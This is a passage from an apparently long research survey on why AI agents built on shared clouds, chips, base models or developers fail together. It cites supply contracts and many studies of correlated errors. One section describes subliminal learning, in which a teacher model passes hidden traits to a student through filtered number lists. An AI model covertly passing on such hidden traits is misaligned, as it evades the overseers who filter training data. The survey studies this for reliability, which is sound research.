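Several of the companies in Synergy's ranking are each other's customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 before the company sold shares to the public, is the clearest evidence. American law requires the filing to describe risks to the business, including its dependence on suppliers.

The table lists Anthropic's main commitments to buy computing power. The figures for the three largest clouds are from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), and those for SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, are from the same outlet's *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The last row is from a Wall Street Journal report on a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

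| Supplier | Spending Anthropic has agreed to | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | Investor, seller of Claude, rival developer |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion through 2036 | Investor, seller of Claude, rival developer |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Investor, seller of Claude, rival developer |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Rival developer |
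| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion through 2033 and 2034 | Smaller clouds that rent out Nvidia chips |

No row accounts for much more than a quarter of the total of about $476 billion, but the annual amounts are less even because the contracts run for different periods. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December 2026. The minimum commitment to Amazon, spread evenly over ten years, is $11 billion a year. SpaceXAI, a competing lab, may therefore be Anthropic's largest supplier of computing power for the next two years or so.

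Because of these contracts, some companies listed separately in the cloud rankings depend on one another. SpaceX, a new entrant, had a 3% share in the third quarter of 2026, worth about $5 billion. Anthropic's payments at the full rate will come to $9.3 billion a quarter, so Anthropic may provide much of SpaceX's cloud revenue. Anthropic is also ranked as a cloud supplier, although it rents much of its computing power from companies higher on the list. A customer that moves from Amazon's cloud to Anthropic's own service may therefore still have its requests run on Amazon's machines.

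Ownership of capacity is harder to measure than revenue, because a company that uses its own chips for its own models earns no cloud revenue from them. Contracts give partial information about capacity, often in gigawatts, a measure of the electricity the computers use. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that by early 2026, Anthropic's long-term commitments covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) mentions OpenAI's agreements for ten gigawatts with Nvidia and six with AMD, and its five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle. These figures describe future purchases, some of which may never take place.

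Because Google supplies Anthropic, the online shop could run its writing agent on Gemini and its reviewing agent on Claude and still depend on Google's computers for both. But Anthropic also uses other clouds, so an outage at one need not stop every agent that runs on Claude, as long as the others have enough spare capacity. Amazon's Project Rainier, which runs Claude, is spread across three American states, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025).

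The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A survey may therefore count Amazon and Google as two suppliers when both are selling Claude.

Cloud companies have also invested heavily in the labs. Hindustan Times puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about 9%. A shared investor matters more when a supplier has to choose between customers. It doesn't make two models misread the same request, and it can't by itself stop either from running. But Anthropic warned in its filing that the clouds could favour their own models, and Reuters quotes its concern that relying on a few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute". If computing power became scarce, a cloud that also develops models might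 serve its own models first, and agents running on other labs' models would slow down together.

### Chips and the factories that make them

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips, but the big cloud companies increasingly design their own. In October 2025 Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, according to Albergotti, and most of them were used to answer users' requests rather than to train new models. That month, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its tensor processing units (TPUs). Anthropic also uses Nvidia's chips, so if a shortage or design flaw affected one type, the company would still have the other two.

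Google has begun to place its TPUs in other companies' data centres. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) names Oracle and Crux AI as companies through which Google will supply them. This gives customers an alternative to Nvidia in more places, but a customer who moves from Google's cloud to Oracle's may end up on the same kind of chip.

AI chips from different designers largely come from the same manufacturer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's main AI chips and has also made Google's and Amazon's. If a lab divided its computing equally among the three designs, the HHI for chip design would be 0.33, but the HHI for fabrication would be 1 if TSMC made all of them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic named its dependence on TSMC and Taiwan as a significant vulnerability, and listed natural disasters, tensions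 with China, power-grid disruptions and trade restrictions among the possible causes of an interruption.

Advanced chip factories in turn depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. An interruption at TSMC or ASML would slow the supply of new chips to nearly every lab and cloud at once, so buying from more labs or clouds would give a customer little protection.

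## Agents that run on the same base model

Two agents that run on the same base model use the same weights, so given the same text, they compute the same probabilities for what comes next, apart from tiny rounding differences. The shop's three agents therefore have the same knowledge and the same gaps in it.

Copies of a model can still behave differently because each may receive different text, including its instructions and role, its memory, the documents it reads and the results its tools return. They can also differ by chance, because the software usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. An early choice affects all the later ones, so two runs with identical instructions can produce different results.

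*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour varies between runs by running four models repeatedly on 200 questions. Even the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question. But when a model did behave consistently on a hard question, its answer was usually wrong. The automatic scoring marked 52 of 61 such answers wrong, though about 30% of those 52 were correct but worded differently, which leaves roughly 36 real errors. Repeating the run would not have exposed most of these errors.

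### An experiment with 18,000 tasks

Bhardwaj and colleagues directly tested how sharing a base model affects joint failures. They preregistered the experiment, fixing their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting results. In each task, one agent handed its output to a second. The retail and finance tasks included adding up an order, applying a refund policy and checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had met every strict requirement, so no scoring model could add correlated errors.

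The first agent always ran on Mistral's open-weight model Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on another copy of that model, on Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B, or on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each combination received 6,000 tasks.

| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both would fail if independent | Both fail | Both fail, when at least one does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
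| Mistral Small (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral (same company) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma (different company) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

Both copies failed on 2,177 of the 2,418 tasks that at least one of them failed. Replacing the second copy with either of the other models cut the odds ratio to between a seventh and a sixth of its value. The ratio remained above 100, so different models also failed together far more often than independence predicts.

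In this arrangement, a bad output from the first agent can spoil the second agent's work, which would raise the joint failure rate whatever models they used. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran two other arrangements in which the agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. Pairing different models weakened the association between the agents' failures there too. In one of these arrangements, the odds ratio was about 155 for two copies and 19 for Mistral Small with Gemma. Across all three arrangements, the researchers compared a pair of copies with a mixed pair six times, and the copies' failures were more closely associated each time. Only two of the six comparisons belonged to the preregistered main test.

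Changing the company as well as the model made no consistent difference. The odds ratio was significantly lower for Gemma than for Ministral in only one of the three arrangements, and in that arrangement the overlap between failures did not change. The experiment tested only one replacement model from each company, so it can't show whether using a model from a second company helps in general.

One arrangement included a control, in which two of the three agents always ran on Mistral Small while the third agent's model changed. The two copies' overlap stayed between 83% and 85%, so other differences between the conditions probably did not affect the results. This range is a better guide than 90% to how often copies fail together when neither can pass its mistakes to the other. Some of that overlap must come from tasks that are hard for any model.

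The results may not carry over to stronger models. Mistral Small is a fairly small model that failed nearly 40% of these tasks, and the researchers did not test two copies of a leading model. In a secondary run, the much stronger Grok 4.5 went first, followed by Mistral Small. Grok failed only 33 of 1,901 tasks, but Mistral Small also failed all 33. The replacement models in the main test also differed from Mistral Small in ability, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more or less capable one.

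The set-up may have made the copies more alike than they would be in practice. The temperature was only 0.2, which allows little random variation, and answers were limited to 160 tokens, which may itself have caused some failures. The tasks were short and had fixed rules, unlike much of the work companies give agents. The three authors, all independent researchers, wrote both the requirements and the scoring code. They decided to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the results, but their preregistered measure also showed a significantly stronger association for two copies than for Mistral Small with Gemma.

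### Models derived from a common base

Derivative models fall between identical copies and separately trained models. Further training changes some of a model's weights, often only slightly, and the model can retain much of what it learned before.

Kim and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which adds image processing to a related text-only model. When both got a multiple-choice question wrong, the two models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. The average for all pairs of the 71 models in this comparison was 60%, against 33% by chance.

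Two models from different companies agreed even more closely. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the business software company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong, so they differed on only about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. One may derive from the other, or both from a third, but a mistake in recording the answers could also produce such a match.

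Most models with something in common are less alike than agents that run on the same base model. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, pairs with the same architecture (network design) agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjustment for characteristics such as company, size and accuracy. Two developers can use the same architecture but train their weights separately, so this figure probably understates the effect of deriving one model from another.

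Models derived from the same base model can also resemble each other internally. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two versions of the open model OLMo 3, one for following instructions and the other for longer reasoning. For each of ten traits, the researchers extracted a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity that makes the model show the trait. A vector from one version also helped predict what the other version wrote when it had the trait. In one comparison, a version's own vector reduced the prediction error by 61%, and the other version's vector by 57%. Vectors did not carry over between models from different families.

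### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training can also make related models more alike when one learns from text that another has written. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered a surprising form of this, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
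2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They train a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model but never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, a student trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats named the cat 87% of the time.

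Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on shared starting weights. A simplified version supposes that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change d. On any training text, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jd, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to a small change in each weight. A training step of size η that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by:

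student's change = η × JᵀJd

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

d · (student's change) = η × |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so a small enough step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, even if the training text contains only numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer holds. The argument also does not strictly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher and student have the same weights but different instructions. In that experiment, the instruction may have much the same effect as adding a steering vector.

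Cloud and colleagues found that number lists did not pass on a trait between different base models. Later work found exceptions, but the effect was weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used Pythia, a family of very small open models trained several times with different random starting weights and the training data in a different order. They counted the students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did.

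| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

No single shared feature was necessary for transfer, but transfer was much stronger when the teacher and student were the same model. Tang and colleagues found the same contrast in OLMo models, although starting weights mattered less there. A few students gained a lot from an unrelated teacher, up to 61 points in Pythia.

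Most of these experiments are about favourite animals, which matter little for reliability. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead. The teacher, a version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6 trained to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, answered 11,000 everyday instructions. A student with the same base model improved at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far below its teacher. A control student trained on the ordinary model's answers stayed at 26.6%. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored about the same as its control, at 9.5% against 9.3%.

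Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the student receiving the same opening instructions in training and testing. In one case, a student named the wolf 50% of the time with matching instructions and 13% without any, compared with 9% before training. Nief and colleagues attributed the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion came partly from unsuitable training settings. Training all the weights can also pass on a trait, but it needs far more data.

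Traits can sometimes pass between different base models through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that this prose still contains faint traces of the trait, which people and models can often detect. A shared base model matters much more when traits pass through number lists than when they pass through prose. A vendor that trains its reviewing agent on the writing agent's text could pass on a hidden habit, even after removing everything suspicious from the text. The risk is greatest if both agents started from the same model.

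### Different roles and instructions

An easy way to seek independence is to give copies of one model different jobs. Ji (2026) tested this in *More Debate, Same Evidence* with three agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat and judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One acted as a sceptic who looked for contradictions, another as an advocate who looked for support, and the third as a subject expert who checked whether the evidence covered every part of the claim.

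The roles helped more on some sets of claims than on others. Across six sets, the correlation between the sceptic's and the advocate's errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, and the correlation between the advocate's and the expert's from 0.67 to 0.93. By the formula for the effective number of agents, the three were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.4 independent ones. The agents read each other's arguments before giving their final verdicts, so copying may explain part of the correlation. The 0.98 comes from a set of long claims, almost all of which the panel rejected, including nearly all those that the evidence supported.

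Ji then tried seven alternative sets of instructions. The best raised accuracy on 120 new claims from 53% to 59%, though the gain could have been chance given how many alternatives Ji tried. The panel got the remaining 49 claims wrong under the original instructions and every alternative, so combining the alternatives could not have raised accuracy further.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared different personas with different models. Up to 16 agents voted on questions from seven standard tests, using three small models from different developers. The best average accuracy was:

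| | Same instructions | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| Different models | 71.5% | 76.9% |

Personas added half a point when all the agents ran on one model, while mixing models added six. The comparison somewhat favours the mixed groups, because the same-model figures are averages across three models, including the weakest. A buyer would normally compare a mixed group with copies of the best model. Personas added more than five points to the mixed groups, so different instructions may be more useful when the models also differ.

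Personas also produce little variety on questions with no right or wrong answer. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) asked people and language models to give answers that would differ from another player's. Even with 50 different personas, the models did much worse than people.

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents using models from the same family often succeeded or failed together. These correlations were much stronger on factual questions than on mathematics and reasoning, and they often grew stronger when the agents debated or worked in a chain.

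### Randomness and repeated attempts

Raising the temperature makes copies produce more varied text, but voting benefits only if their wrong answers vary too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers from one model match. If n attempts at a problem are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, the chance that two wrong attempts match is:

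P(match) = sum over all wrong answers of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If six attempts are wrong, four with one answer and two with another, the chance that two of them picked at random give the same answer is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 47%.

Althoubi ran two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 eight times on each problem, at a temperature of 0.6. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before answering or skip this step, so the two modes can be compared without changing the weights. Reasoning made matching errors more likely in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, the chance rose from 38% to 51% on a set of mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on hard science questions with four options. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On the mathematics problems, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so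 voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it.

Some errors appear in every attempt, so copies of the same model would vote unanimously for the wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer in 15 random attempts and in its most likely response. According to Althoubi, the researchers found that these errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger.

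The best evidence for relying on randomness comes from competition mathematics. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that repeated attempts by one model at a temperature of 1.0 were almost uncorrelated, and that wrong answers scattered over many values. Giving the attempts more varied instructions lowered the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, because randomness had already produced most of the useful variety. Voting works well when wrong answers are scattered, but every attempt can still fail on the hardest problems, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. For programs written by language models, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) similarly found that changing the temperature altered the spread of faults but left failures positively correlated.

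### Different documents

Copies of a model can provide more independent information if each reads a different source. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a small language model estimate figures from invented memos about companies' quarterly revenue. Bara combined the estimates as if their errors were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained the true figure 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. It was far too narrow because the calculation treated every new reading of the memo as new evidence.

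The range from sixteen reports on one memo was right 40% of the time, compared with 93% when each report was on a separate memo. When the model read one memo repeatedly, its reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72. At that correlation, repeated readings can't reduce those errors more than 1.4 independent readings would, however many there are.

Bara's experiment used only one model and one kind of document, and many of the model's errors were arithmetic mistakes, which can vary from memo to memo. A consistent misreading would not average out as those mistakes can. If the shop gave each agent a different document about returns and none said when the 30 days begin, all three agents could still count from the order date.

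## How often models from different developers make the same mistakes

A buyer who wants a second agent that makes different mistakes will often choose one that runs on another developer's model. In the experiment with Mistral and Gemma models, doing so weakened the correlation between the agents' failures, but the correlation remained strong. That experiment covered only a few models, but researchers who compared dozens or hundreds found that models from different developers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. It is harder to tell how much of this agreement reflects faults in the models, because hard questions, tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys can also cause it.

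### Two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison. They took models' answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's Helm, and calculated how often each pair of models agreed when both were wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
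| Agreement if models chose wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of having the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Effect of both models being more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others fixed. "More accurate than average" here means one standard deviation above the average, roughly the top sixth of models. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random.

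On Helm, the share of mistakes on which two models agreed depended much more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. A buyer who replaces two mediocre models from one company with two excellent models from different companies may therefore get a pair that makes fewer mistakes but agrees on a larger share of them. On Hugging Face, two models with accuracy one standard deviation below average agreed about as often as two average ones, while a strong and a weak model agreed slightly less often, so similar accuracy may matter there as well as high accuracy.

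Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a person's. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, even a large group of models is equivalent to no more than 1.5 independent ones. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a difference that could be due to chance.

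Goel and colleagues used CAPA, which accounts for models' confidence, and also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. The finding is more credible because it appears with two measures, though faulty answer keys could exaggerate it in both.

Most of the models in these two studies came out in 2023 and 2024. Developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, and the studies cannot show whether the trend has continued.

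### Legal questions and forecasts

Newer models also share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and some older and weaker ones. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

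That figure may not be comparable with the 60% on Helm. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then a question that only one model got wrong counts as 100%. When three models fail and choose at random among three wrong options, the most popular option still gets 63% of their answers on average.

The researchers' test of voting is easier to interpret. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The vote beat 11 of the models and the 74.6% average across all 15. But a majority of 15 independent voters with that average accuracy would have been right on about 98% of questions, so the actual vote achieved only about 40% of the improvement over the average that independence would have given. Voting could still help a buyer who doesn't know which model is best, but a buyer who does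 know would do better to use it alone.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But 15 models guessing at random among four options would do just as well, because the chance that at least one guesses right is 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%. The 98.4% figure alone therefore doesn't establish Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group collectively knows the answers and that voting fails to bring them out.

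The researchers also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that ability matters more than the developer. But this comparison also counts right answers. Two models as accurate as Opus and Gemini must agree on at least 77% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

Forecasts can be used to test for shared mistakes without multiple-choice options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about whether an event would happen, all with known outcomes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of every event. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Taken at face value,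 this makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Some models may have learned the outcomes from their training data. To check for this, Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and nearly certain. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78. The check can miss outcomes that only one or two of the models knew, but this would tend to make the models' errors less alike.

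A more serious problem is that both models' errors are measured against the same outcome, which can make the errors correlate even if the models err independently on each event. Suppose half of all events happen. If an event happens, two forecasters independently say 80% or 40%, with equal chance. If it doesn't, they say 20% or 60%, again independently and with equal chance. Their errors have a correlation of 0.8, because both forecasts are always too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. Much of the 0.77 correlation could arise this way. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research and may not be comparable.

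The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared tendency. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of 11 points.

### Faulty keys, hard questions and tempting options

Faulty answer keys would have to be common to explain the leaderboard results. They could account for all the agreement above chance on Helm only if they caused 40% of joint errors (40% × 100% + 60% × 33% = 60%). For one pair of models on Helm, both marked wrong on 22% of the questions, nearly 9% of the key's answers would have to be wrong. For two very accurate models, fewer faults would be enough.

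Some questions in the Colombian test were flawed, although legal experts had reviewed them. Of the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly, two depended on a document that the models did not receive, one was ambiguous, one concerned a contested legal doctrine, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". But the majority vote was wrong on about 48 questions, so removing all ten would still leave at least 38 errors.

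The effects of difficulty and tempting options are harder to separate because each main measure deals with only one of them. Hard questions have little effect on Kim and colleagues' measure, but tempting options can distort it. The reverse is true of Tieman and Markou's measure, CWA.

Tieman and Markou applied CWA to 38 models, some from 2026, on ten benchmarks (standard tests) covering subjects from school mathematics to expert-level science. Tempting wrong options did not explain all the agreement on wrong answers, which still averaged about 0.14 after their correction for chance. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that whenever either model is wrong, both give the same wrong answer. The chance level was between 2% and 10% on eight of the ten benchmarks. If it is 5%, a score of 0.14 means that two models give the same wrong answer in 18% of the comparisons in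 which at least one is wrong.

Hard questions could explain much of the rest. Suppose two unconnected models each fail 75% of the time on 40% of the questions and never on the others. Suppose also that when both fail, they give the same wrong answer half the time. Difficulty alone would then give them a corrected score of 0.23. The cause of shared errors may matter little to a buyer choosing a reviewing agent for these same tasks, because the second model misses the error either way. The cause matters more for predicting failures on other tasks, where different questions will be hard.

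The multiple-choice format also makes agreement more likely, because each question has only a few wrong answers. But agreement above chance does not seem to shrink when there are more options. It was 27 percentage points on Helm, where every question has four options, and 30 on Hugging Face, where most have ten. This comparison is rough because the two leaderboards cover different models and questions.

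### Requests with many good answers

Open-ended requests have no answer options and usually no answer key, so researchers can measure how similar the models' answers are but not whether the models made the same mistake.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied 100 requests that people might send to a chatbot, such as writing a motto or a product description. In their main analysis, 25 models each answered every request 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and scored how similar these were. For each pair of different models, the average score was between 0.71 and 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. Some models from different developers even used the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

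It is unclear what scores to expect from answers that really are different. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this range only as a reference for the scale. Two sensible answers to the same request will score higher because they have the same topic and often a similar format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. One answer might compare time to a river, for example, and the other to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. By that standard, answers from the least similar models in the original study were hardly more alike than answers expressing different ideas, and answers from the most similar models scored only about 0.1 higher.

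Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned another result. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked the 50 most similar answers, which came from about eight of the 25 models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model kept to its own kind of answer, and they would come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The result lies between the two, and nobody knows what it would be for 25 different people.

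Schaeffer and colleagues did find that the models often had the same idea. When 43 of the models from the original study wrote metaphors involving time, 90% of their answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be reflecting a common human habit. The researchers began collecting answers from people for comparison, but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of those answers.

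Models may also be becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues at Duke University (2026) tested 69 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. One model gave no usable answers. They compared only models that came from different providers and had similar release dates. When models were asked for unusual uses of ten everyday objects, the average distance between their answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On the 100 requests from Jiang and colleagues' study, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

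The decline appeared in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each with a different selection of models. But the earliest groups contained few models, and each model answered each request only once. Changes in the length or layout of answers could also have affected the scores, because embeddings capture more than meaning.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided this problem by asking models for a single word and counting exact matches. The October 2026 version covers 105 models and 96 requests, up from 44 and 31 in July, and nearly every model answered each request eight times. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked for any word. For 28 of the 96 requests, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. Oak was just as common when models could answer at any length, so the one-word limit did not cause the agreement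 on trees.

Parikh found that the models' answers were more concentrated than those of American students in an earlier survey in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of the students' first answers. When naming trees, 31% of the students put oak first, so two of their first answers picked at random would both be "oak" about 10% of the time, compared with about 90% for two of the models' answers. The comparison is approximate because the students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one at a time.

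Models that avoid the most common answer tend to choose the same alternative. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were "mustard". Models from the same family also share rare answers more often than Parikh's statistical model of their general habits predicts. Reasoning before answering made the answers of 22 of 25 models more conventional. Similarly, Althoubi found that reasoning made a single model's wrong answers match more often.

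Parikh's results do not clearly confirm the trend that Patel and colleagues found at Duke. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models give more conventional answers than their predecessors, but several recent Claude models give less conventional ones. Parikh found no significant overall trend when comparing models within the same size class, small or large.

None of these one-word answers is wrong, but the same tendency could cause errors when a request is ambiguous, as the online shop's was. If models from every developer count the 30 days from the order by default, running the three agents on three different models would not expose the problem. The census makes this plausible, though choosing a tree is very different from interpreting a request for software.

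### Whether similar answers predict shared errors

If models that write similar text also make the same mistakes, a buyer could look for independent models by comparing samples of their writing. To test this, Tieman and Markou collected 190,000 answers from their 38 models to Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests. They measured each pair of models' similarity in two ways and compared the results with the pair's errors on the ten benchmarks.

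The corrected score for shared errors was nearly the same whether or not a pair's answers were similar in meaning, as measured with embeddings. It was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar.

Their second measure uses data compression, which shortens a text by exploiting its repeated patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. Let C(x) and C(y) be the compressed lengths of texts x and y, and C(xy) the compressed length of the two joined together:

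distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If one text compresses to 400 bytes, another to 500 and the two together to 700, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6.

Two texts can also appear similar because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts did not predict. This part depends on the order of the characters, and therefore on patterns of wording.

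This measure did predict shared errors. The corrected score fell by about half, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar fifth. Question difficulty cannot easily explain the difference, because all the models took the same tests and the pattern remained after adjustment for accuracy.

However, distance only weakly predicts how often any particular pair of models will share errors. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared errors averaged −0.22. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, including two mathematics tests with numerical rather than multiple-choice answers, but clearly different from zero on only four. It was strongest, at −0.45, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge.

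The result also depends on the shuffling step. Without it, pairs of models whose text differed more shared slightly more errors. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group of models chosen for their different writing would do better in a vote.

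## Why separately developed models come to resemble each other

Competing developers may train on much of the same text, learn from each other's models, refine their models in similar ways and choose similar designs. Capable models may also become similar because they all represent the same world. Each cause would have different effects, so researchers can in principle tell them apart.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it matters |
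|---|---|
| Overlapping training text | Models share errors that come from particular documents, and lose them if developers remove those documents |
| Training on another model's outputs | A model shares its teacher's unusual errors more often than other models do |
| Similar post-training | Models become more alike when their developers refine them |
| Similar architecture | Models with different designs make different errors even after training on the same text |
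| Convergence with capability | Models trained on separate text become more alike as they improve |

Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models, which usually differ in several of these respects at once.

### Overlapping training text

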